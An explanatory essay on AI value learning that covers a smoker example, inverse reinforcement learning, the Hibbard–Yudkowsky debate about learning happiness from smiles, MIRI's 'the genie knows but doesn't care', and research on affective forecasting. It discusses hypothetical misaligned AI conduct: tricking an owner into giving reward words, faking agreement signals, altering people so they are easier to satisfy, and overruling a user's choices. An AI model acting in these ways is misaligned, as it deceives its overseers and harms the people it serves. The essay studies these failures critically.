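# Can an AI know what people want better than they do, and can it learn values from human examples?

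## What it means to know what someone wants

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to get machines to infer what people want from examples of what they do, say or approve of. The hope is that a very capable AI, after watching people for long enough, might understand their wants better than they do, since people often fail to pursue their own happiness. Whether that could work depends on what "wants" means and how much information about wants a record of the past can contain.

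A woman might buy a packet of cigarettes every day but say she wants to quit, and be happiest on the occasional day when she doesn't smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) uses a similar example, someone who smokes daily and regrets it, to point out that a model could predict such a person's behaviour well and still miss what she values.

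Her conflict is common. Of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022, 67.7% wanted to quit and about half tried, but only 8.8% succeeded (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024, *Adult Smoking Cessation*). It is a little less certain that she would be happier on days when she doesn't smoke. In a study reported by Brown University (2010), Christopher Kahler and colleagues followed 236 people who were trying to quit. Those who quit temporarily were in their best mood at the check-ups when they were abstinent, and their mood worsened after they relapsed. But the check-ups were weeks apart, everyone in the study was also a heavy social drinker, and a better mood may help people abstain as well as result from abstaining. Quitting also doesn't make everyone feel better. In a 2020 survey of 1,379 ex-smokers in four countries, about half reported only good effects on their well-being,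 while 27.3% reported at least one bad effect (*Experienced Effects on Well-Being following Smoking Cessation*). So the woman in the example is plausible, but she doesn't represent every smoker.

### Four answers about one smoker

Suppose an AI had a perfect behavioural record of her, meaning everything it could observe of what she has done, said or written so far, including every purchase and every promise to stop. The answer to "What does she want?" would still depend on which of several things the AI meant by "want".

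Her choices, meaning what she actually does with the options she has, suggest that she wants cigarettes. Economists call wants inferred from choices "revealed preferences", and much existing technology relies on them, for instance by showing people more of what they click on. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that this is not good enough, because a person may click on something without benefiting from it or valuing it.

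Happiness is how good her life feels to her, measured either moment by moment or as overall satisfaction. By this standard she should stop smoking, although the answer could depend on the measure, since the minute in which she lights a cigarette may be the best of her morning even if smoking makes her day as a whole worse. Happiness is also narrower than what philosophers often mean by well-being. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, counts health, security, education and relationships as parts of a person's well-being, and an AI that aimed at those would have a reason to get her to quit however she felt about it.

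Her considered wish is what she would choose after reflecting on the relevant facts. She would probably quit, but she might weigh the risks and how miserable the first month would be, and decide to carry on. Gabriel discusses a similar idea, the preferences a person would have if rational and informed, and notes a drawback. The designer has to apply a corrective filter to people's actual choices, so the result is no longer simply an observation.

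She also has values, as societies do. These are the things she holds to be worth pursuing, including things other than her own happiness. Say she works nights to pay for her mother's care and smokes to stay awake. She would be happier if she gave up the job, but she has no intention of doing so. An AI that assumed she wanted only her own happiness would get this badly wrong. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) explains that looking for values is appealing because preferences depend on how a person currently understands the options, and goals are often just strategies for pursuing a value. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct their preferences from their values, norms and reasons. On that view, her preferences are useful evidence about her values, but an AI should not make satisfying those preferences its aim.

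### Predicting her, identifying what she wants, overruling her

The claim that an AI could know people better than they know themselves conflates three abilities, and evidence that an AI has one is weak evidence that it has the others.

The easiest kind of knowledge about what a smoker wants is a prediction of what she will do, such as buy a packet tomorrow. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2002) reports American figures which suggest that an observer may well predict what smokers will do better than they can themselves. Among high-school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a packet a day, 74% of those who expected to have quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who expected to continue, so their forecasts had no predictive value. An AI could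 predict what these heavy smokers would do just as well without their forecasts, but it would be ignoring some of the best evidence of what they wanted.

Identifying what someone wants is harder, because different wants can produce the same behaviour. Gruber and Mullainathan compare two economic accounts of smoking. In one, the smoker weighs the pleasure against the later costs, including addiction, and decides that smoking is worth it. In the other, she is patient about the future but impatient about today, so she always means to quit and never does. Both accounts predict that she will buy fewer cigarettes if the tax on them rises, so purchase data alone can't show which account describes her. Yet the tax harms the first smoker, who pays more for something she enjoys, and helps the second, provided she recognises her own weakness, by giving her the push to quit that she lacked.

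Gruber and Mullainathan therefore looked at how happy people said they were, rather than at how they behaved. In American and Canadian surveys, people whose characteristics made them likely smokers became happier when cigarette taxes rose, which supports the view that smokers smoke reluctantly. American survey data from 2005 to 2010 do not show the same effect. Even a solid result would have answered the question only for someone who already accepted happiness as the measure.

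Her own statements do not settle what she wants either. *Learning (meta-)preferences*, an essay on AI control, considers an AI that assumes people know what they want and act on it. If a person's words and deeds conflict, such an AI could treat either as the true preference, and nothing in its design favours one over the other. Addiction complicates this further, since an addict may prefer to continue even though, had they never started, they would have preferred not to. More data of the same kind would not help. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that no one can infer what people want from their behaviour without some assumption about how they go wrong.

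Even if the AI correctly concludes that she would be happier without cigarettes and would, on reflection, give them up, that doesn't give it the authority to cancel her order. A doctor can be right about what a patient needs and still need the patient's consent. Whether the AI may cancel depends largely on what she has asked for. If she told it last week to refuse any order for cigarettes, then refusing follows one of her instructions over another, which is much easier to defend than a refusal the AI decided on by itself.

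Deferring to people has its own problems. Gabriel asks why revealed preferences should have any authority, given that people choose things that harm them and sometimes want to harm others. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had hard lives may come to want less because they have stopped hoping for more. An AI that gave them what they asked for would perpetuate their deprivation. I don't think any amount of observation can settle when an AI should defer to people, and Gabriel's argument suggests why. What ought to happen doesn't follow from facts about what people do and believe, because people can be mistaken.

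### Would the AI care?

An AI might know exactly what she wants and not help her get it. A tobacco company with a perfect model of this woman, including her wish to quit, could offer her discounts on the evenings when her resolve is weakest. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) illustrates the point with evolution. People understand that natural selection made sex pleasurable because it leads to reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway. A machine that understood human intentions would likewise have to be designed to pursue them.

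How a system learns may matter here. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on advanced AI, describes an owner who calls some of a machine's actions "friendly". If the machine's reward is hearing that word, tricking the owner into saying it works as well as earning it. A value learner would instead treat the word as evidence of something else, and a word obtained by trickery would be useless as evidence. One commenter on the guide objected that the owner's word is what makes an example count as good, so a machine could fit its training examples perfectly by learning to extract the word. I think both have a point, because the guide describes what a successful value learner would do, while the commenter is asking how anyone would get one.

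### Policies, rewards and working backwards

Researchers use the term "policy" for a complete description of what an agent does in every situation. The smoker's policy includes stopping at the kiosk after work and smoking after dinner, but also what she would do in situations she has never been in, such as a month in hospital. Her recorded behaviour is only a sample of it. Through imitation learning, a machine can copy her policy from enough examples, without any assumption that her choices are good.

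A reward function is a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how much the agent wants it. In chess, a simple reward function gives 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. In reinforcement learning, a designer supplies the reward function and the machine finds, by trial and error, a policy that collects as much reward as possible. An observer can also use a reward function to describe what a person wants. For a smoker, it would need numbers for the cigarette, the money, the cough and the broken promise to herself, none of which anyone has observed directly.

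Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The method looks for a reward function under which the observed behaviour would have been a good choice, and a machine can then use that function as its own goal. This is useful because goals carry over to new situations better than habits do. A car that has learned what drivers are trying to achieve doesn't need to copy how they do it, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that used the method on 110 million trips to infer how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, safety and scenery. The project improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24%.

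Most drivers are trying to get where they end up, so their destinations usually show what they want. Ng and Russell's definition assumes that all observed behaviour is optimal in this way, which implies that a smoker who is trying to quit wants to smoke. Researchers usually relax the assumption by allowing for random mistakes, as Evans and colleagues note, but that helps little with the smoker because she makes the same mistake every day.

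### Why learn values at all

Nobody knows how to avoid these difficulties by simply writing down what people want and having a machine follow it. An AI told to keep this woman from smoking could lock her in her flat. Soares gives the example of a superintelligent machine told to cure cancer without harming the patient, which could still steal resources or kidnap test subjects. People can forbid such actions by name, but only the ones they think of. He cites a 2002 experiment in which a program had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and picked up signals from nearby machines, a possibility the researchers had never considered.

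Leaving out a single human desire could spoil the result. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that shares every human desire except the one for novelty, and that steers the world into repeating the same "best" day forever. The site calls this implausible as a forecast, but the example shows why a nearly complete list of desires may not be good enough, at least if the AI is powerful enough to get exactly what it aims at.

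Learning from examples removes the need for a full list of what people want. Soares points out that hardly anyone could write a rule for recognising a cat in a video, yet machines learn to do it from labelled pictures. *Superintelligence 21* compares a value learner to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. The aim is fixed, but the learner has to find out what it involves. Gabriel objects that somebody still has to judge whose behaviour the machine learns from and whether to leave out people who behave appallingly.

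The examples also all come from the past, before the situations in which the AI will act. Gabriel notes that they will be scarcest for rare situations such as emergencies, where a mistake could matter most. Rawat and Rust add that reward functions which fit past behaviour equally well can imply different behaviour once the environment changes. Suppose a woman smokes a packet a day, and a new pill ends nicotine craving overnight. Before the pill, "she loves smoking" and "she dreads withdrawal" explain her habit equally well. Afterwards, she would keep smoking if she loved it but stop if she had only dreaded withdrawal, and an AI that had settled on the wrong explanation could not have discovered its mistake from the record.

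## Hibbard's proposal to learn human happiness from faces and voices

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed building machines whose basic motive would be human happiness and which would learn from examples what happiness looks like. He wanted an alternative to rules such as Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. He argued that rules are ambiguous and take judgement to apply, and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes".

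Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever a machine had been doing and unhappiness discouraged it. The complex machines would also learn to predict happiness, much as investors' programs learn to predict share prices, and would use the predictions as values too. Hibbard wanted them to predict measures such as health and wealth and use those predictions in the same way.

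Prediction matters for someone like the smoker, whose face might well show pleasure as she lit a cigarette. A machine that valued only the pleasure it saw at that moment would hand her another, while one that predicted how she would feel over the next ten years might not.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness could raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people, so he modelled his machine on a mother, who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any interests of their own, because people would not understand their thinking well enough to resolve a conflict. But it is doubtful that happiness is all people want, and even if it were, the machine would still have to learn the right concept of happiness. That part of the plan drew the best-known criticism.

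### Smiles that fit the same examples

The critic was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2003 he objected that quintillions of tiny mannequins would meet the goal of Hibbard's machine just as well as happy people would. In his later version of the objection, the machine would tile the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

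In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky explains the objection with two sets of data. The first is the training set, in which a person labels three smiles as positive examples and some frowns, some cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. The second is what the AI encounters after it has learned from these labels and become superintelligent, including another human smile, a galaxy and some molecular smiley faces. The AI could count only the human smile as a smile, or the molecular faces too, and either answer would be consistent with all the person's labels.

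He also counts the possible concepts. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with almost 20,000 digits. A concept, in this sense, is any way of sorting the images into smiles and non-smiles. Since each image can be put in either group, there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

The arithmetic is easier to follow with four-pixel images. There are 16 of them, and 2^16, or 65,536, ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. Each label rules out half of the remaining ways, so after ten labels 64 are left. For each of the six unlabelled images, 32 of those ways make it a smile and 32 don't. A learner that treated all ways of sorting alike would therefore have no basis for classifying an image until someone had labelled it.

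Real learning methods have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to favour some rules, such as simpler ones, over others that fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky's count proves that which rule a method learns depends on this bias. It doesn't prove that a machine's bias will differ from a person's. He supports that claim with examples.

One is a story about the US Army that may be a legend, since he never found the original source. Researchers trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone, and it then sorted another 100 photographs without a mistake. But it did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

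In another of his examples, which bears more directly on learning from the past, an AI learns the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greeks. It could not work out from those pictures whether it would be murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose case became a national dispute. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so whoever labelled the pictures would never have had to weigh the considerations her case raises, and the labels would not reflect them.

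### Telling a smile from a picture of one

Hibbard thought the smiley faces were absurd. His email *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), which began a long public argument with Yudkowsky, said that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognized human expressions better than any person and would "certainly not be fooled". In *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he called Yudkowsky's assumptions contradictory because they required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, suspects that most lay people would side with Hibbard.

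Yudkowsky answered that a superintelligence could tell the two apart, and so could an ordinary neural network, because the pixels differ. He worried about whether the AI would classify each of them as a good or a bad example, since nothing in a picture marks it as either. If the researchers in the tank story had wanted a weather detector, they could have used the same photographs and labels, and learning to detect tanks would have been the mistake. Yudkowsky had written a few days earlier that an AI does not get to review its code and reject it if the result seems wrong, because the AI is the code and has no other standard for judging the result.

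Hibbard replied that people constantly rely on agreement about categories, and that almost everyone agrees a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify things as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. He had already proposed a design of this kind in 2004. One set of processes would learn to recognise people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. Another set would learn how to act, and its reward would be the happiness that the first set recognised. Yudkowsky objected that tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" could then replace the smiley faces. A powerful machine could manufacture the signal of agreement, just as the machine in the earlier example could trick its owner into saying "friendly".

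Hibbard (2003) had given a different answer in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, using an example from childhood. Babies love their mothers because of touch, warmth, milk and smiles, and as they learn more about the world, they connect those simple values to a much richer understanding of the mother. The sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved Hibbard himself, but it never occurred to him to drug her or to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. The example shows that concern for a person can grow out of simple signals, though it shows this only for human brains. Yudkowsky later complained that Hibbard was predicting the machine's behaviour by imagining himself in its place.

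Hibbard changed his mind about hard-wiring and wanted the machine to go on learning what people and their emotions look like. He also listed conditions for a fairer test of his ideas, such as having the machine give dead people the lowest possible happiness score, so that it would have no reason to kill unhappy ones. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. But Hibbard did accept Yudkowsky's suggestion that the machine should "classify in the same way humans do", agreeing that this was better wording than saying it should recognise emotions as accurately as humans do.

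### "Capability does not imply motivation"

Between April and July 2012, Hibbard discussed the question in writing with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). Hibbard argued that people are good at learning what others value when they are close to them for a long time, so machines much more intelligent than people should be able to do it too. He said a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence would also be intelligent enough to learn human values.

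Muehlhauser largely agreed, provided that learning and maximising "human values" was a coherent request. But he wrote that capability does not imply motivation. He thought billions of possible goals would lead a superintelligence to wipe out humanity, and that getting the first superintelligence to learn and pursue human values would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, quoted in Quanta Magazine, is a more general version of this claim. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it leaves open how often a particular way of building AI would produce a dangerous goal.

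Hibbard's main counter-argument was that every reasonable person gives human extinction the worst possible rating, so an AI whose goals combined people's values in any of a broad range of ways would also rate it worst and avoid it. Muehlhauser disputed the premise, saying that most people believe some fates are worse than death and that some philosophers think it would be better if humanity painlessly ceased to exist. The AI would also need to know what counts as a human. Another problem is that Hibbard's argument starts from an AI that already has people's values as its goal, and Muehlhauser doubted that anyone knew how to build one.

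Hibbard conceded that he had no proof of a solution, that any summary of values a person could write down would be inaccurate, and that he should remove the word "broad" from his claim. Muehlhauser accepted that the politics of powerful AI was also a very hard problem and was unsure whether it was harder than the technical problem. Hibbard worried most about politics. He feared an AI that knew the values of its rich and powerful owners accurately and dominated everyone else for their benefit.

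In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (September 2012) admitted a more serious mistake. An AI rewarded for people's satisfaction will do best by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. For example, it might leave the smoker's cough alone and alter her so that she no longer minds it. Yudkowsky had described something similar in *Magical Categories*, where he wrote that a weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people, but a powerful one could wire their faces into permanent smiles. This objection is better than the one about molecular smiley faces, because it applies even if the AI recognizes smiles perfectly. Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face argument, which he now called moot.

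In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, Hibbard replaced the old design with one in two stages. In the first stage, many separate AIs of about human ability talk to people, while another AI only observes and builds a model of the world that includes each person's values. In the second stage, a different AI acts. To judge a possible future, this AI shows it to the people in the model and has each of them rate it from 0 to 1.

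The safety of the scheme depends on which version of a person gives the rating. Here u_now stands for the values the smoker holds when the second AI starts work, and u_later for the values she would hold in the future it is considering. An AI that maximised u_later(future) could raise its score by making her indifferent to coughing. Hibbard's AI maximises u_now(future), so it gains nothing by altering her. The AI also gives more weight to raising low ratings than high ones, which addresses his earlier worry about averages. The drawback is that it judges every future by today's values. Hibbard considers updating the model from time to time, but by then the AI could already have influenced the people it was learning from.

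The Singularity Institute gave the paper a prize for AI safety research, and in December 2012 Hibbard joined his former critics there as a research associate, as he notes on *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a web page listing his writings.

### What language models add to the argument

In his 2012 paper, Hibbard also suggested that machines might learn human values statistically, as translation programs had learned language. He noted that programs that learned from large samples of real language translated more accurately than those that followed linguists' rules, which had never been very accurate. Large language models, which learn by predicting text from an enormous body of human writing, have largely proved him right about machines learning to describe values. If you ask a current model whether a galaxy full of molecular smiley faces would be a happy place, it will say no and give sensible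 reasons.

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argues that MIRI's researchers should therefore see alignment, the task of getting an AI to pursue the right goals, as easier than they had thought. His evidence is GPT-4, an OpenAI model that others have since far surpassed. He distinguishes understanding human values from specifying them and from caring about them. An AI that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent. To specify them, people need something they can consult that judges how good or bad any outcome is about as reliably as an ordinary person could. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected understanding to be the obstacle, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about people. But he thinks MIRI did expect specification to be hard, whereas GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people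 intended, even when that differed from their literal words.

Yudkowsky replied under the essay that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He said the hard part was always making it prefer those things. MIRI's slogan for this is "the genie knows, but doesn't care", the title of an essay by Rob Bensinger, who worked there at the time. Bensinger argues that programmers have to give an AI its goals while they understand human values imperfectly, and before the AI is clever enough to help. He says that once it is clever enough, it will understand exactly what they meant but keep pursuing the goals they actually gave it.

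The old texts support both sides. Yudkowsky granted in 2006 that a superintelligence could tell a smile from a smiley face. But in *Magical Categories* he called the real problem "one of communication", meaning that no training data could fully convey the boundaries of a category like "good". He was worried that the machine would learn the wrong concept, and language models have made that worry less pressing. They also weaken Bensinger's argument about timing, because they grasped human values well long before superintelligence, while developers could still retrain them. Barnett quotes a colleague of Yudkowsky's who concedes that neither of them expected AI to handle language so well so early.

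So Hibbard was right that machines could learn what people value. But his design also needed that knowledge to motivate the machine, and an accurate description of happiness is weak evidence that it does. The tobacco company with a perfect model of the smoker could also describe her wishes. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett finds it more plausible that GPT-4's good behaviour is genuine than that the model merely predicts human morality without caring about it, though he adds that this doesn't guarantee smarter systems will be easy to align.

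MIRI has not changed its position. In 2025 the host of the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Nate Soares, MIRI's president, why the helpfulness of ChatGPT and Claude shouldn't give people hope, and Soares answered with a comparison to human evolution, as he had in his 2015 paper. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the thesis of his book with Yudkowsky is that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. A review in Lawfare the same year called this claim unproven and listed the difficulty of alignment among the questions the book leaves open.

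More helpful behaviour from chatbots will probably not settle the matter. In Yudkowsky's story, a weak AI pleases people because it has no other way to get smiles. This account predicts good behaviour at this stage, and so does the view that the AI cares about people. His account is therefore hard to refute with present systems, and a critic may fairly ask what observation would count against it. The two views predict different behaviour only when an AI knows it could get what it was trained to seek more easily by doing something people would hate.

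## Experiments on whether people choose what makes them happy

Hibbard's machines would have pursued people's happiness, which gives people what they want only if what they want is happiness. Some economists make a similar assumption when they use happiness surveys to measure how well people's preferences are satisfied. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues tested this assumption in *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (2012). They described pairs of options to 2,699 people in the United States and asked most of them both which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

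The respondents were patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative sample of adults, and students at Cornell University. One scenario offered two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and left time for seven and a half hours' sleep a night. The second paid $140,000, but its unusual schedule left time for only about six. In other scenarios, people chose between income and a lasting legacy, or between low rent and a short commute. As a check on the method, students chose between an apple and an orange, a choice in which little besides enjoyment should matter.

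On average, people's choices matched their predictions of what would make them happier 83% of the time. In the Denver sample, 12% chose the better-paid job although they thought they would be happier with more sleep, while 1% did the opposite. In all seven scenarios that involved money, more people chose the money than expected it to make them happier. Among students who expected one option to make them happier than the other, only 5% gave conflicting answers about the fruit, but 38% did about whether to follow a passion or pursue a more practical career, and nearly all of those picked the practical career. Agreement was lowest in the scenarios that the researchers had modelled on students' own important decisions, so the 83% average is a poor guide to the choices that matter most.

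Asking about only one salary understates how many people would give up some happiness if the terms were right. Some Denver patients considered the choice between legacy and income at three different salaries. About 12% gave conflicting answers at any one salary, but 22% did so at one or more of them.

To find out what else people were pursuing, Benjamin and colleagues had the students compare the options on eleven other aspects of life. Predicted happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in their choices, the eleven other aspects alone explained 21%, and all twelve together explained 41%. Happiness was by far the best single predictor. Among the other aspects, a sense of purpose mattered most, followed by control over one's life, family happiness and social status. These aspects mattered more in the decision between passion and career, where adding them to happiness raised the variation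 explained from 24% to 37%.

All the choices were hypothetical, and asking someone both questions may lead them to think the answers should differ. When the researchers put the two questions to separate groups, the average gap fell from 10.8 to 7.4 percentage points, so asking both questions together explains some of the disagreement but not most of it.

### A stranger's report against one's own forecast

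Benjamin's respondents were predicting their happiness, and people may predict it badly. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts. In the six studies of *Immune neglect* (1998), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found that people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as a break-up, an electoral defeat or being denied tenure. In *Affective Forecasting* (2005), Wilson and Gilbert use the term "impact bias" for people's tendency to overestimate how strongly and for how long they will react to events. They think it occurs partly because people forget how much else will occupy their thoughts, and partly because people don't foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happened and recover.

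If imagination is the problem, people can instead ask someone who has already had the experience. Gilbert and three colleagues tested this in 2009 with five-minute speed dates, as National Geographic describes in *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy a date with one of eight men. Some had seen the man's profile and photograph, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. After predicting, each woman saw the information she had missed, so all of them knew the same things before their dates. Predictions based on the other woman's report were about half as far off as those based on the profile and photograph. National Geographic gives the number of women as 33 and the paper's abstract gives 25, probably because the abstract leaves out the first woman to meet each man, who supplied the report.

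In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, believing that someone would judge their personality from it. All of them received the least flattering of three possible verdicts. Beforehand, one group read descriptions of all three verdicts and then predicted how they would feel. The other group learned only how one student had felt on receiving the least flattering verdict before making their predictions, and their errors were 63% smaller. However, people did not believe that relying on someone else's experience worked better. In the first experiment, even after their dates, 75% of the women thought that the profile and photograph would have given them the better forecast.

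An AI could apply the method on a large scale, using reports from thousands of people who took a particular job or gave up cigarettes, and it wouldn't have to share people's reluctance to trust those reports. That reluctance seems to matter, since Walsh and Ayton (2009) found that other people's reports improved forecasts less when the forecasters also had information about the event. This is some of the best evidence that an AI could know better than people do what would make them happy.

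But Gilbert and colleagues mention a limit themselves, in a passage quoted in Bownds's *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (2009). They write that a stranger's report beats imagination when people differ little and imagine badly, that it does worse when the opposite is true, and that there is no way to know which is more typical of everyday life. Gilbert suspects that people differ very little. In Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), he predicts that if two random people ranked all human experiences from best to worst, their lists would overlap by 99%. Even if this guess is right, many hard decisions are between options that would be close together on the list. The speed-date result is also based on very few women, and neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated.

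Other psychologists have disputed the impact bias itself. In *Accuracy and Artifact*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012) argue that many studies compare people's predictions of how they will feel about an event with how they later feel in general. For example, before an election, a researcher asks a voter to imagine that Barack Obama has won and predict how happy she will feel in general. Because she has just pictured the victory, she predicts how happy she will feel about it. Days later, the researcher asks how happy she feels in general, without mentioning the election, so her prediction looks exaggerated. In one of their studies, 75% of participants misread the first question in this way.

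Levine and colleagues also pooled 84 studies with 9,870 participants. People overestimated their feelings by 0.80 standard deviations, a large error, when researchers waited before asking how they felt in general. The average overestimate was almost zero when researchers asked how people felt about the event immediately after it.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that this analysis had left out many studies that contradicted it and miscoded others. Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) responded in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* with an experiment on whether even a short delay makes a difference. People who had read a summary of an article about a child's death expected to feel bad after reading all of it, giving an average rating of 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the whole article and rated their feelings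 immediately averaged 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Others, who watched a neutral two-minute video between reading the article and rating their feelings, averaged 2.93.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood, and this is probably the most important error for someone deciding whether to take a job or leave a partner. They may be right about how much it will hurt when they think about it but wrong about how often they will think about it. People don't always overestimate, though, so an AI that assumed they did would sometimes overrule a person who was right. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* cites studies in which people underestimated their feelings and others in which they were accurate. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, also note that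 several studies concern rare events such as elections.

### Wanting something without liking it

People may know what they enjoy and still pursue something else. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure something gives us, from "wanting", how strongly it attracts us. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, he recalls that until the late 1980s he and his colleagues believed the two necessarily went together. Like most researchers at the time, they thought the brain chemical dopamine produced pleasure.

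Experiments on rats changed researchers' minds about dopamine's role in pleasure. A rat can't describe its pleasure, but it licks its lips at a sweet taste and gapes at a bitter one, much as a human baby does. Rats that had lost almost all their dopamine would starve with food in front of them, yet they licked their lips as usual when Berridge put sugar solution in their mouths. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, a review of research on the loss of pleasure, describes studies in which extra dopamine made rats run more eagerly towards sweet food and eat more. But changing dopamine levels did not reliably change how much animals or people appeared to like a reward.

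Addiction is the clearest case in people. *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* says that an addict's "wanting" can remain extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, even when the addict knows it is harmful. The smoker might buy her daily packet because seeing the kiosk sets off a craving. Her purchases would then be good evidence that she craves cigarettes, but poor evidence that she enjoys or values smoking. The same may be true of people who check social media all day but feel slightly better when an experimenter pays them to stop.

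*The neurophysiological Behavioral Perspective Model of consumer choice* explains that Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson write "wanting" in quotation marks when they mean this kind of craving, and without them when they mean an ordinary desire with a goal the person could state. So a smoker can want to quit and "want" a cigarette without contradicting herself.

Some neuroscientists think wanting and liking are less deeply separated. Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, calls the separation "apparent". In his theory, the same goal makes an animal seek a reward and produces the emotion when the animal gets it. This is efficient because genes need to specify each goal only once. But Rolls accepts that learned cues can draw an animal towards a reward and that this contributes to addiction, which is enough to support the argument about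 the smoker. Outside such cases, wanting and liking generally rise and fall together, so what people pursue is decent evidence of what they enjoy.

### Mistakes and other goals

Someone who makes a choice that lowers her happiness may have made a mistake, because she mispredicted how she would feel or gave in to a craving. Or she may be pursuing something other than happiness, such as duty, achievement or her family's welfare. An AI trying to help her would need to know which, since it should warn her about a mistake but help her pursue a goal.

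Researchers disagree about how to interpret such choices. Christopher Hsee and colleagues, whose earlier experiments also found people choosing options they expected to enjoy less, regard these choices as mistakes. They think people give too much weight to considerations that seem rational, such as the size of a payoff, and too little to how they will feel. When Benjamin and colleagues asked the students, only 7% said that any conflict between their choices and their happiness answers was a mistake, though 23% thought they would regret one. Many students explained that they had put their family and friends or their long-term careers ahead of their own happiness.

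Weak self-control may explain some of the conflicts. In 28% of cases, what people said they would choose differed from what they would want themselves to choose. But purpose, family and the other goals still helped explain people's choices after the researchers excluded those cases. The students' explanations are not conclusive, because someone making Hsee's error probably wouldn't notice it. But bad forecasting can't explain these students' choices, because they chose options they expected to make them less happy.

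In one of Benjamin and colleagues' pilot questions, choosing against one's own expected happiness seems especially hard to explain as a mistake. Students compared a world in which women have gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they haven't. Significantly more students chose the world with these freedoms while expecting to be happier in the other than did the reverse.

The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that people want more than good experiences. He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience by stimulating the brain. Someone floating in its tank could believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse to plug in, because they want to actually do things and to be a certain kind of person.

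Later experiments suggest that refusing the machine is weaker evidence than Nozick thought that people care about more than experience. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When he told them only that their real life was different, about half chose to stay. Most chose to stay when told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, and about half did even when told that they were really a rich artist in Monaco. De Brigard concluded that people strongly prefer the life they already have, which would also make them refuse to plug in. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven later found that more people would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences than would connect to a machine, so distaste for the machine probably also explains some refusals. Still, about half of De Brigard's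 students chose to leave for a real life they knew nothing about, which would be odd if experience were all that mattered to them.

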